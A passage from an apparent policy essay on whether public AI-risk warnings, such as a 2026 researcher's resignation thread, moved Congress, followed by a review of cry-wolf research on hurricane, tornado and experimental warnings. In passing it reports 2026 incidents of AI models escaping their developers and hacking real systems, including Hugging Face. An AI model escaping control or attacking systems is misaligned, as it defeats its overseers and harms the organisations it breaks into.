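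President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Biden had been able to act within months because an executive order needs no votes in Congress, and his successor could undo it with a signature for the same reason. The American institute for testing models lasted longer. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and that two senators wanted to give it a basis in law through a bill that would have it develop voluntary standards. Britain also kept its institute but replaced "safety" in the name with "security". Both institutes outlived the enthusiasm that created them, which resembles what Peters and Hogwood found for earlier surges of attention.

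The Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement in 2023, had a political arm that co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same state senator, which requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. It's hard to say how much credit the statement deserves, but the center followed its warning with a draft law, as Kingdon's theory implies advocates should.

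### 2025: AI 2027 and its readers in government

Vice President JD Vance was the most senior official known to have read *AI 2027*. In May 2025 he told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* that he had "read the paper". Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause, and Americans could end up at the mercy of Chinese AI.

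*AI 2027* presents the race with China as part of the danger. But a reader who already fears China can take it as a reason to move faster, and Vance's answer leaned toward that reading. A forecast can reach the White House without its author's recommendations, especially if the author has not written them yet.

Federal policy that year mostly favoured speed. In February, before the scenario came out, Vance told a summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In July the administration published an action plan called *Winning the Race*, but it also called for research on controlling AI systems and for tests of national security risks. Nobody in the administration is known to have credited the scenario for these provisions, though a defender of the scenario might see some influence in them.

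Congress's biggest fight over AI that year was about whether to stop states from regulating it. The House passed a ten-year ban on state rules the day after Vance's interview appeared. In the Senate, Ted Cruz helped lead an effort to keep a version under which states could lose some federal funds. Senators removed it by 99 votes to 1 in early July, according to Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight*.

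Fear of superintelligence may have helped to defeat the moratorium on state AI laws, but a more common complaint was that it took power away from the states. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican representative, raised both objections, saying she would not vote for the development of Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reports that 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans, urged Congress to drop the ban. State lawmakers could oppose losing the power to legislate whether or not they worried about extinction. The vote left states free to make their own rules but created no new ones.

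Congress passed one law on AI misuse in 2025, the Take It Down Act, sponsored by Senators Cruz and Klobuchar. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images without the subject's consent, including fakes made with AI. The harm was familiar, and its victims could describe it to a committee. The same two senators were central to the 2026 talks, so a lack of experience working together does not explain why they failed then.

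A frightening estimate of AI risk had little effect on Cruz in 2025. Elon Musk had put the odds of AI destroying humanity within ten years at perhaps 10% or 20%. Cruz replied on his podcast that if there were going to be killer robots, he'd "rather they be American killer robots than Chinese", as Government Technology reported. In September he released a framework that the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* called "light-touch". A year later, Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" after Hubinger gave a very similar estimate, so something other than the probability must have changed his tone.

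Later that September, Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley introduced the bill they would try to revive in 2026. It would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems for dangers including loss of control. *AI 2027* could have influenced the bill, since it had come out less than six months before, but the two senators had been holding hearings on AI since 2023. Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) places their bill among several guardrail proposals that autumn, while Cruz was still interested in trying again for a moratorium on state rules. None of these had become federal law by the time of the OpenAI and Anthropic escapes in the summer of 2026. *AI 2027* therefore did not produce a binding federal law before those incidents made its influence harder to judge.

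### September 2026: the Coxon thread and the replies

Jacob Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model. On 8 September he wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused them of racing towards AI that could improve itself.

Evan Hubinger's reply may have mattered nearly as much. Former employees had criticised AI companies before, but the companies could treat them as outsiders. Hubinger still ran alignment science at Anthropic when he publicly agreed with Coxon. Most coverage reported his estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction. Stanciuc notes that this was a personal estimate and that many serious researchers put the probability far lower. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". That admission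 is easier for a legislator to use, because a committee can ask a company to produce its plan but cannot audit a personal probability estimate.

OpenAI responded quickly to the alarm, emailing congressional offices on 9 September to urge them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation" (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). That Saturday, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry had to slow down, and Altman and Musk supported him. Rahm Emanuel, once Barack Obama's chief of staff, told the Associated Press that he had never known an industry to ask for regulation like this (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

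On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and invited colleagues to a briefing with Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the pre-election recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

The people with the power to schedule votes and sign bills were much less receptive. Johnson called the industry's warnings overstated and said that a moratorium would cost America its edge over China. Trump called the danger a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president and that the government already had tremendous power over the companies. The government had shown that power in June, when the White House invoked national security authority to force two of Anthropic's models offline, as Stanciuc notes.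 That was the most forceful federal action on AI that year, and it came three months before the thread and needed no new law.

### Did the thread start the Senate talks?

The strongest claim that the thread influenced Congress comes from people with knowledge of the talks between Klobuchar, Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune. They said the bill "was motivated largely by the resignation", according to LaCasse's summary of a report by the news site Semafor.

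The bill was planned before Coxon resigned. On 30 July, almost six weeks earlier, Klobuchar said at a hearing that she and Thune would advance a bill on AI risks "immediately" after the August recess. Whitford (2026) reported it the same day in *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*. The 2026 draft built on a bill that the pair unveiled in November 2023, which GZERO Media describes in *Senators push bipartisan AI bill for increased transparency, accountability* (2023). Klobuchar had explained the earlier version as a measure for high-risk settings such as health care and public safety, so the senators were adapting an existing solution to a newer and more frightening problem.

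The thread could still have changed the pace or ambition of the talks. The most interesting possibility is that it persuaded Cruz to join. Klobuchar did not mention him as a partner in July, but by 10 September he was one of the three negotiators, and as chairman of the Commerce Committee he could decide when it would consider a bill. But it is unclear when he joined, and the summer's hacks could have persuaded him just as easily. People close to a negotiation also have reasons to connect it to the biggest story of the week, because doing so makes their bill look urgent.

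Some coverage in September gave the impression that a Senate bill already existed. Stan reported that the negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. That was a draft. Thune and Klobuchar had not released a text by 15 September, and on 29 September it was still uncertain whether they could introduce one before the election. Other members had introduced bills, and most of the main proposals were older than the thread:

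| Proposal | Sponsors | Before the thread | End of September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department tests of advanced AI | Hawley, Blumenthal | Introduced in 2025 | No floor vote |
| FRONTIER Act: large developers publish safety frameworks | Obernolte, Trahan | Introduced in July 2026 | No floor vote |
| A "kill switch" in powerful models, and power for Homeland Security to order shutdowns | Lieu, Moran | Already proposed | No floor vote |
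| Duty of care, and federal power to block unsafe models | Thune, Klobuchar, Cruz | Promised in July 2026 | Not introduced |

The thread gave these bills publicity. Solender writes that the warnings had "breathed new life into" existing proposals, and the clearest example is Hawley and Blumenthal's request for a vote on their bill, which had waited for almost a year. But their letter cited the recent hacks, which they said had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do. Legislators often choose reasons they expect colleagues to accept, so Coxon may still have influenced them. Their choice does suggest they thought a hack would persuade other senators better than a resignation.

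### Three weeks in the Senate

Optimism about the talks lasted about a day. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, raised concerns on X on 9 September, and that by 11 September senators were again arguing about how far to go. Cantwell, who was not in the negotiations, opposed a light-touch approach and did not want Congress to override state laws unless the federal standard was strong.

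By 15 September, even the sponsors sounded doubtful. Thune called his bill the "right approach" but wondered whether it would get "any traction". John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw no proposal close to a vote. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, asked a reporter, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" after listing other things Congress had failed to finish, including a budget.

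Senators looked for faster ways to pass AI legislation. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek unanimous consent for a bill requiring a kill switch that companies would control. Unanimous consent skips most of the normal procedure, but a single senator can block it. Kennedy thought his idea was the only feasible one and told Everett and Gold that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably during the session after them. Another route was the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to use that bill for a narrower purpose, an exemption from competition law. Competition law can stop rival companies from making agreements, potentially including one to slow down, so an exemption could matter a good deal if the companies meant what they had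 said about doing so.

On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the committee would not act before the election. "I'm frustrated by that," Cruz told Everett and Gold. He said the committee could not take up the bill before then because the two parties still had not agreed on it.

### Which stream was missing

In Kingdon's terms, the problem stream was in place in September 2026. Millions of people had read the warning, models had broken into real computer systems, and the heads of the leading companies said they were worried.

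The policy stream contained many proposals. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow. Some were serious, including one described in Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. That bill, which predated the thread, would let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Most analysts concerned with AI safety thought it was a good bill with a couple of flaws. So proposals were available in September 2026, despite the common complaint that AI warnings arrive without one, but Congress had no single text that enough members would accept. Members disagreed about whether to override state laws and about who should be able to stop a model, and a viral post could do little to settle either question.

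The political stream was missing because the president opposed restrictions, the Speaker would not act before the recess, and a Senate bill needed 60 votes. The House was about to leave until after the election, so even if Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz had agreed on a text on 15 September, it could not have become law that autumn without a special effort by a Speaker who didn't want it. Overriding a Trump veto would have required two thirds of both chambers.

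The political obstacles to an AI bill predated Coxon's resignation. In *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, published in June, Hashim expected an earlier House bill to fail because Democrats did not want to give Republicans a win before the midterms and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too. Three months later, the thread had given both parties more reason to talk about AI but had not changed those incentives. Democrats who expected to win the House could also wait until January to write a stronger bill. Ted Lieu, a House Democrat, was already privately proposing a select committee on AI in case his party won.

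Under those conditions, even a warning that had persuaded most legislators would probably not have led to a law, so the absence of one is poor evidence that the thread had no effect on them. But an advocate hoping for quick action could have seen from the congressional calendar that it was unlikely.

### Other explanations for September

The cyber incidents are the strongest alternative to the thread as an explanation for the activity in Congress. They came before it, and some of the responses to them can't have depended on Coxon. *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Faegre Drinker from the day he resigned, already mentioned an "AI Kill Switch Act" that its sponsors had proposed in response to hacks by rogue models. Hawley was also preparing a subcommittee investigation into the hack of Hugging Face and sent OpenAI 16 questions about it.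 LaCasse put the cyberattacks in the headline and mentioned the resignation only briefly.

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." The escapes may have come close, although they killed no one and caused no damage that most voters would notice. Solender adds that Congress now tends to pass large bipartisan laws only around crises, citing the major laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns that it passed in the period after the Capitol riot and during the Covid pandemic. If Warner is right, a forecast might mainly prepare legislators to recognise such a moment when it comes.

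The evidence that the July letter from AI company employees led to the bill is weaker. Klobuchar announced the bill two days after the letter came out, but senators don't usually put together a joint bill that quickly, and Thune said at about the same time that he had been working on it for quite a while. The letter may have had more effect inside the industry, by making it easier for executives to support a slowdown in September.

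Amodei's call for a slowdown came on 12 September, after the Senate talks had become public, so it did not start them either. It could have strengthened them, since a senator who worries about harming an industry may be less worried when its leaders ask for rules. Trump, however, found it suspicious that business leaders would want regulation that might bankrupt them.

The election gave members a reason to be seen doing something about AI, which was easy. It also discouraged them from compromising with the other party, and passing a law required compromise. These incentives would produce roughly what happened in September, with many letters, briefings and announcements but hardly any votes.

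In California, Newsom signed two AI safety bills shortly before or around the time of the thread. SB 813 has the state designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models by 2028, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. LaCasse reported both laws in the week of the resignation, too soon for the legislature to have written and passed them in response. California had spent more than two years arguing about earlier versions, including the vetoed SB 1047. Its record suggests that persistent sponsors and a legislature under one party's control can do more to pass laws than a week of national attention.

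### Why earlier resignations had less effect

Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI in May 2024 is a good comparison because he left the same week Schumer's group published its roadmap. Senators were thinking about AI, and Thune and Klobuchar already had a bill. Leike had also led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, so he was better placed than Coxon to judge its safety efforts. Yet his complaint that safety had lost out to "shiny products" prompted no comparable burst of activity in Congress.

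Coxon reached more people than Leike partly by describing a danger to every reader rather than a company's priorities. But wording isn't the whole explanation, because Mrinank Sharma's equally alarming resignation reached far fewer people. Sharma resigned before the Hugging Face hack, which fits Coxon's own view that timing mattered most.

The replies were different too. Within a day a senior employee at Coxon's old company had agreed with him and given a numerical estimate of the danger, and within a week the heads of several companies were asking for a slowdown. Leike had been one unhappy former employee, but a legislator who ignored the warnings of September 2026 would have had to explain why the industry was wrong about its own products. Congress was also preparing a bill whose sponsors included the Senate majority leader, so reporters who asked what Washington would do got a concrete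 answer.

The next person who resigns would find these advantages hard to reproduce. Coxon chose his words and the day he posted them, but he had no control over the hacks or the state of the Senate talks. By the end of November, neither his resignation nor Leike's had led to a federal law.

### From the midterms to the new Congress

AI companies kept trying to shape the legislation. On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend the model.

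Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates were furious about the draft bill. They thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The draft also let the independent evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering companies the easiest checks at the lowest price. Anthropic said its wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

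Anthropic also influenced the Senate talks. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relays a report that the three senators had nearly agreed on a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Anthropic wanted companies to disclose the risks of their systems publicly, which people who suspect regulatory capture might not have expected. But it objected to giving the Commerce Department continuing power to seek court orders against developers. Public alarm had helped put AI on the agenda, and a company whose staff had raised much of that alarm was now negotiating over how strong enforcement should be. This somewhat supports the worry that attention benefits whoever has lawyers and a draft ready.

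In the November elections Democrats won enough seats to take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. They will then run the committees, which can hold hearings and demand documents without the president's agreement. But Trump can veto bills until his term ends in January 2029, and most bills will still need Republican votes in the Senate.

Some members of Congress have started to prepare for AI legislation. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran are launching a House caucus on AI safety and innovation. Amodei predicted "an intense time for AI legislation" and said he would take part. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican, replied that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them, and that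 Congress will never "bite the hand that feeds it".

A more ordinary obstacle is deciding who is in charge. *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that committees with competing claims to AI were slowing the effort down. Senator Ruben Gallego had proposed a select committee with power to subpoena executives, and Senator John Hickenlooper had asked the candidates for majority leader to take up AI safety on their first day. Trahan and Obernolte had revised the FRONTIER Act to create an Office of AI Security inside the Commerce Department. LaCasse had noted in September that Democrats on existing committees might not want to share their authority with a new one. A new viral warning might worsen these disputes by making each committee more eager to lead.

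Senator Elissa Slotkin wants a joint congressional committee modelled on the one that oversaw atomic energy after the Second World War. Physicists had warned officials about nuclear weapons for years, mostly in secret. Congress created the atomic energy committee in 1946, the year after the United States dropped atomic bombs on two cities.

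## What research on false alarms in hazard warnings finds

About forty years of research on hurricanes, tornadoes and laboratory versions of them suggests that people who have been through false alarms mostly still respond to the next warning, though often a little less readily than they otherwise would. Researchers disagree about how much responses weaken, and some have found no effect. This research is a natural place to test the similar fear that failed AI forecasts will discredit later ones, although sirens and AI forecasts differ in important ways.

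### From the laboratory to the coast

Shlomo Breznitz, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, made the fable a subject of research with his 1984 book *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms*. He told volunteers they would receive painful shocks, then cancelled the shocks. According to the science magazine Nautilus, he found that every false alarm made the warnings less believable. He also thought embarrassment played a part. As Mackie notes, someone who responds to a false alarm may feel foolish for having believed it and regard the preparations as wasted.

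Lost trust may affect a family's decision to evacuate before a hurricane less than it affects how a volunteer in an experiment responds to the threat of a shock. The family also has to consider the house, the roads and what the neighbours are doing, while the volunteer has little to consider besides the person making the threat.

In 1996, Hurricanes Bertha and Fran both seemed to be heading for the South Carolina coast and prompted evacuations there, but both came ashore in North Carolina instead, as Dow (1998) explained in a talk. People who had left for Bertha had therefore recently experienced a false alarm when they were told to leave for Fran. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied how residents responded to the repeated orders and found no clear cry-wolf effect. Residents preferred to judge the risk for themselves and felt that official orders took no account of their own situation. Baker's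 earlier analysis of hurricane evacuees (1991) also suggested that most people who evacuate unnecessarily will go again.

This is encouraging for forecasters, but it covers a series of only two false alarms. Both storms also did damage in the next state, so people in South Carolina had little reason to doubt that the threat had been real.

### Tornado warnings

Tornadoes are a harder test because about three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. That share also varies by place, so researchers can study whether people behave differently where false alarms are more common.

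In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) analysed American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false alarm ratio. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The national ratio fell over the period, which they estimate reduced deaths by 4% to 11%. They also calculated that the National Weather Service could not have reduced casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms.

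This is the best evidence that false alarms do serious harm, because people can't exaggerate a death rate as they can their survey answers. But it is indirect, because Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether the people who died had heard a warning and ignored it.

Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, studied how warning errors might lead people to respond less. In a large regional survey, people who thought the warning system was inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take protective action in a hypothetical tornado warning. The researchers then matched the answers with the official record of warnings and tornadoes, and found that people's sense of the system's accuracy depended partly on the errors they had experienced and partly on their knowledge and background. The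 study found some support for each step from error to lost trust to weaker response, but for the last step it measured only what people said they would do.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people what they had done during 17 weather events. They completed 804 telephone interviews between 2008 and 2010, each within a month of the event. They compared the answers with each county's false alarm ratio over the previous three years.

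The respondents rated how frequent false alarms were in their area on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time). Almost 65% answered 1 or 2, although the actual share of warnings that were false alarms was above 50% in most of the areas. Once the researchers controlled for other factors, this share did not predict the ratings, but people who trusted local weather providers more thought false alarms were rarer.

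However, people in counties with a higher actual false alarm ratio were less likely to have done anything in response to the event, and especially to have taken shelter. The odds of taking any action work out about 18% lower for each extra 10 percentage points in the ratio. For a household that would otherwise have a 70% chance of acting, a 10-point increase means a chance of about 66%.

False alarms could, oddly, change what people do without changing how common they think false alarms are. People may get used to sirens without keeping count, or the counties may have differed in some way that the researchers did not measure. Trainor and colleagues thought their result was the first direct quantitative evidence linking actual false alarm ratios to protective behaviour, but they urged significant caution in interpreting it. Only 11% of the sampled phone numbers led to an interview, women and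 people over 65 were overrepresented, and only two of the 17 events were clear false alarms. People who have just had a tornado nearby may also be more forgiving of false alarms.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, did not find the same link in a much larger sample of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States, surveyed in four groups. As in the telephone interviews, people thought warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates were unrelated to the actual county ratios. But the actual ratios did not predict protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were actually more likely to take shelter, possibly because people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also take warnings more seriously.

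### The road-salting experiment

Counties differ in too many ways for a survey to settle the question. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, avoided the problem by controlling the number of false alarms themselves. They asked 354 psychology students at the University of Washington to play the manager of a company that salts a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 a night, and the company paid a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing on a night it hadn't salted. The students started each virtual month with $35,000, made 60 decisions using real forecasts from two cities in Washington State, and could win a small amount of cash.

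By the cost-loss rule, a manager should salt whenever the chance of freezing is at least 1,000/5,000, or 20%. Most students received advice from a computerised aid. Some had an aid that recommended salting only when the chance of freezing reached 40%, while others had one that did so at 10%. A control group saw only the temperature forecast. The temperature fell below freezing on 18 of the 60 nights.

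| Chance of freezing at which the aid recommended salt | Times it did so | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Freezing nights missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 |

The main evidence of a cry-wolf effect comes from comparing the 10% and 20% thresholds. The more cautious aid, at 10%, produced nine more false alarms (38 of 56 recommendations against 29 of 45), which raised the share of false alarms by less than four percentage points. Even so, students followed its advice less, trusted it less and made worse decisions. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) quotes the researchers' summary that false alarms may be a "subtle contributing factor" when people ignore weather warnings.

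Students were sometimes right to ignore the advice. An aid that recommends salt on 56 nights out of 60 gives a manager hardly any information, and its advice was bad on nights when the chance of freezing was between 10% and 20%, so a student who ignored it then was saving money. The experiment therefore can't fully separate a loss of trust from a correct judgement that the advice was poor.

Reducing false alarms below the sensible level did not help much. Raising the threshold for a warning from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions, although Roulston and Smith had suggested that a higher threshold could win forecasters more cooperation. At 40%, students reported slightly more trust in the forecasts than at any other threshold but followed the advice least, possibly because the aid had given no warning on 11 of the 18 freezing nights.

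Telling students the chance of freezing reduced expected costs more than raising the threshold did. Half of the students with an aid also saw a figure such as "20% chance". At the 20% threshold, seeing the figure cut the average expected cost of a night from about $1,050 to $991. Raising the threshold to 30% without giving a figure cut it only to about $1,033. Students who saw the figure also followed the advice more often.

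Explaining the advice was less successful. In a companion experiment, the same research group showed some students the arithmetic behind the aid's threshold and simply told others that unnecessary salting would pay off in the long run. Neither explanation raised trust or improved decisions. The cost-loss argument may therefore do little to excuse a missed AI forecast, since the students heard much the same argument in a game where it was plainly correct.

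### A test with seasonal forecasts

*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) reports a larger experiment with 2,000 people in the United Kingdom. In each of ten imaginary seasons, participants had 500 points, worth £5, and saw a forecast giving the probability of extreme weather, with a warning attached if the probability was 60% or higher. They then stated the most they would pay for protection. Anyone without protection in an extreme season stood to lose all 500 points.

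For the first nine seasons, one group saw accurate probabilities. A second group saw forecasts that exaggerated the danger, and 48% of its seasons had a false alarm, compared with 13% in the accurate group. A third group's forecasts often failed to warn of danger. In the tenth season everyone received accurate forecasts, so any difference in what they would pay came from their earlier experience.

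Among people who received a warning in that last season, the accurate group offered an average of 330 points for protection and the group used to false alarms offered 305. The false alarm ratio had risen from about 25% of warnings to about 58%, and people offered 8% less. This cry-wolf effect was small, and the probability stated in the forecast mattered more. People who had been through many false alarms still offered more when the forecast gave a higher probability.

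Less reassuringly, false alarms in the first three seasons reduced people's offers in the tenth about as much as false alarms in the last three did. But the ten seasons took participants about ten minutes, so this is weak evidence about whether people would still hold a false alarm against a forecaster after several years.

People in the third group, whose forecasts had often failed to warn them of extreme seasons, became more cautious. They offered 349 points when they received a warning. When they received none, they offered 202, compared with 170 in the accurate group. They apparently learned from being caught unprepared that the danger was greater than the forecasts suggested. LeClerc and Joslyn's students, by contrast, followed a system's advice less when it missed events.

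### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from researchers measuring different things.

| Research | Measure of false alarms | Measure of response | Cry-wolf effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow and Cutter | Two evacuations in one year | Response to repeated orders | None clear |
| Simmons and Sutter | Actual ratio in the area | Deaths and injuries | Yes |
| Ripberger and colleagues | Perceived accuracy | Stated response to a hypothetical warning | Yes |
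| Trainor and colleagues | Actual county ratio | Reported action in a recent event | Yes |
| Trainor and colleagues | Perceived frequency | Reported action in a recent event | None |
| Lim and colleagues | Actual county ratio | Protective action, from surveys | None |
| Lim and colleagues | Perceived ratio | Protective action, from surveys | The reverse |
| LeClerc and Joslyn | Ratio set by the researchers | Decisions in a game | Yes, at the highest ratio |
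| Hembach-Stunden and colleagues | Ratio set by the researchers | Amount offered for protection | Yes, small |

Surveys of intentions may exaggerate the effect of lost trust because they ask people how they would respond to an imaginary tornado. Someone annoyed by last month's false alarm can tell an interviewer that they would ignore the next siren, but still run for the basement when the sky turns green. Studies of actual behaviour are also hard to interpret, because researchers can't assign people to counties at random. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues point out that the frequency of false alarms probably varies with where people live, which varies with their wealth, their attitude to risk and the danger they normally face. Any of these could affect how they respond.

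People in two separate studies greatly underestimated how common false alarms were, although in theory the cry-wolf effect depends on people noticing and counting them. If the same is true of AI forecasts, most of the public will not keep count of failed forecasts as critics of dramatic forecasts expect.

People also disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% of respondents described a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen, such as a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35% described a warning issued without good reason, and some of them spoke of forecasters lying. About 7% thought of a siren test or malfunction, and 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes. Near misses and blunders count the same in the official ratio, but many people judge them differently. Barnes and colleagues had already proposed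 replacing the division into hits and false alarms with a continuum that separates real mistakes from forecasts that fail because the weather is uncertain.

Near misses may explain why false alarms about hurricanes seem to do so little damage to trust. A hurricane that turns away at the last moment and floods the next state gives people frightening evidence that the forecasters were nearly right, while a tornado warning that ends in light rain gives them none. Explaining the false alarm afterwards, as Mackie advises, can make up for this lack of evidence. But when Trainor and colleagues wrote, the National Weather Service had no routine way of telling the public that a tornado warning had been false, or why.

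People in Carnation, a town below a dam in Washington State, reacted differently to the same false alarms. In July 2020 a loudspeaker announced that the dam had failed and told everyone to leave. Workers had set off the alarm by accident. Nautilus counted seven more false alarms over the next four years. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, and the mayor, who drove to the evacuation site each time, found that "nobody's coming up". But the director of the local senior centre said the alarms had left it better prepared. Reactions to Hawaii's false missile alert of January 2018 also differed. At least one person told researchers he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would be more ready to take precautions next time.

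Both communities knew exactly why the alarm was false, but the explanation didn't satisfy everyone. An explanation that amounts to "someone pressed the wrong button" may damage trust more than giving no explanation.

### What a reasonable listener would conclude

A rational person can lose trust in a source after a few false alarms. Suppose a listener thinks there is an 80% chance that a source is reliable and a 20% chance that it is alarmist. Warnings fail to come true half the time if the source is reliable and 95% of the time if it is alarmist. The source then issues three warnings, and none comes true.

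A reliable source would miss three times in a row with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%. An alarmist would do so with probability 0.95³, or about 86%. Bayes' rule combines these figures with the listener's starting belief:

(0.8 × 0.125) ÷ (0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 0.857) ≈ 0.37

The listener's confidence has dropped from 80% to about 37%. The table shows each step and the chance that the next warning will come true, given that the listener can't be sure which kind of source this is.

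| Misses in a row | Confidence that the source is reliable | Chance that the next warning is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 41% |
| 1 | 68% | 36% |
| 2 | 53% | 29% |
| 3 | 37% | 22% |

The listener now thinks the source is probably alarmist but should still give its next warning a 22% chance of being right. If sheltering takes little effort and the danger is deadly, that chance is high enough to justify taking shelter. This may be one reason people who complain about false alarms still go down to the basement. People lose faith in a source before they start ignoring its warnings.

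Trust can also return quickly. If the fourth warning comes true, the listener's confidence rises from 37% to about 85%, higher than where it started, because an alarmist is rarely right. In tornado country, about a quarter of warnings are followed by a tornado, so people there get such confirmations fairly often.

How much false alarms reduce confidence in a source depends on how often the listener expects an honest source to be wrong. Suppose a listener is 80% confident that a source is honest rather than alarmist. If the warnings are about unlikely disasters, the listener might expect an honest source to be wrong 90% of the time and an alarmist 99%. Three false alarms would then lower the listener's confidence only to 75%. If the listener instead expected an honest source to be wrong just 10% of the time, the same three false alarms would lower it to less than 1%.

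In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, no wolf comes after 95% of the honest boy's warnings, the same rate as for the alarmist in the first example. If the two raise the alarm equally often, the villagers couldn't tell them apart by counting wolves and would have to look at the boy's reasons.

Confidence also falls further when the listener blames a whole movement for its members' failed forecasts. If three people each make one failed forecast and the listener judges them separately, confidence in each falls to 68%. If the listener treats them as one movement, confidence in every member falls to 37%, including those who have never made a forecast.

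Real listeners are often harsher than this. In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) ran ten studies with 5,342 participants and found that people hesitate to warn about unlikely disasters because they expect blame if nothing happens. Local policymakers and AI researchers were also reluctant. This fear has some basis, since judges and lawyers in one of the studies considered a decision to warn less justified when the harm did not occur, even though the person giving the warning could not have known that beforehand. If legal professionals judge warnings this way, journalists and voters probably do too.

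False alarms may do some of their damage by discouraging people from giving warnings at all. The post *how much should the ideal person cry wolf*, on the web forum LessWrong, describes people asking whether AI safety researchers had "cried wolf" about an early GPT model. The post's author did not know of anyone who had, but suspected that people who see real risks keep quiet for fear of being accused of it. The author proposes collecting and scoring people's predictions over time, so that they get credit for being right about the odds. A commenter replied that the shepherd and the neighbours have different stakes. If losing the flock would be 100 times as bad as a wasted trip for the shepherd, but only 10 times as bad for the neighbours, a twentieth false alarm may be worth it to the shepherd but not to them.

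### How far this carries over to AI

Taken at face value, the hazard research suggests that a missed forecast has a fairly small effect on how people respond to the next one, which would keep the credibility loss K low. But the warnings in these studies were not much like AI forecasts.

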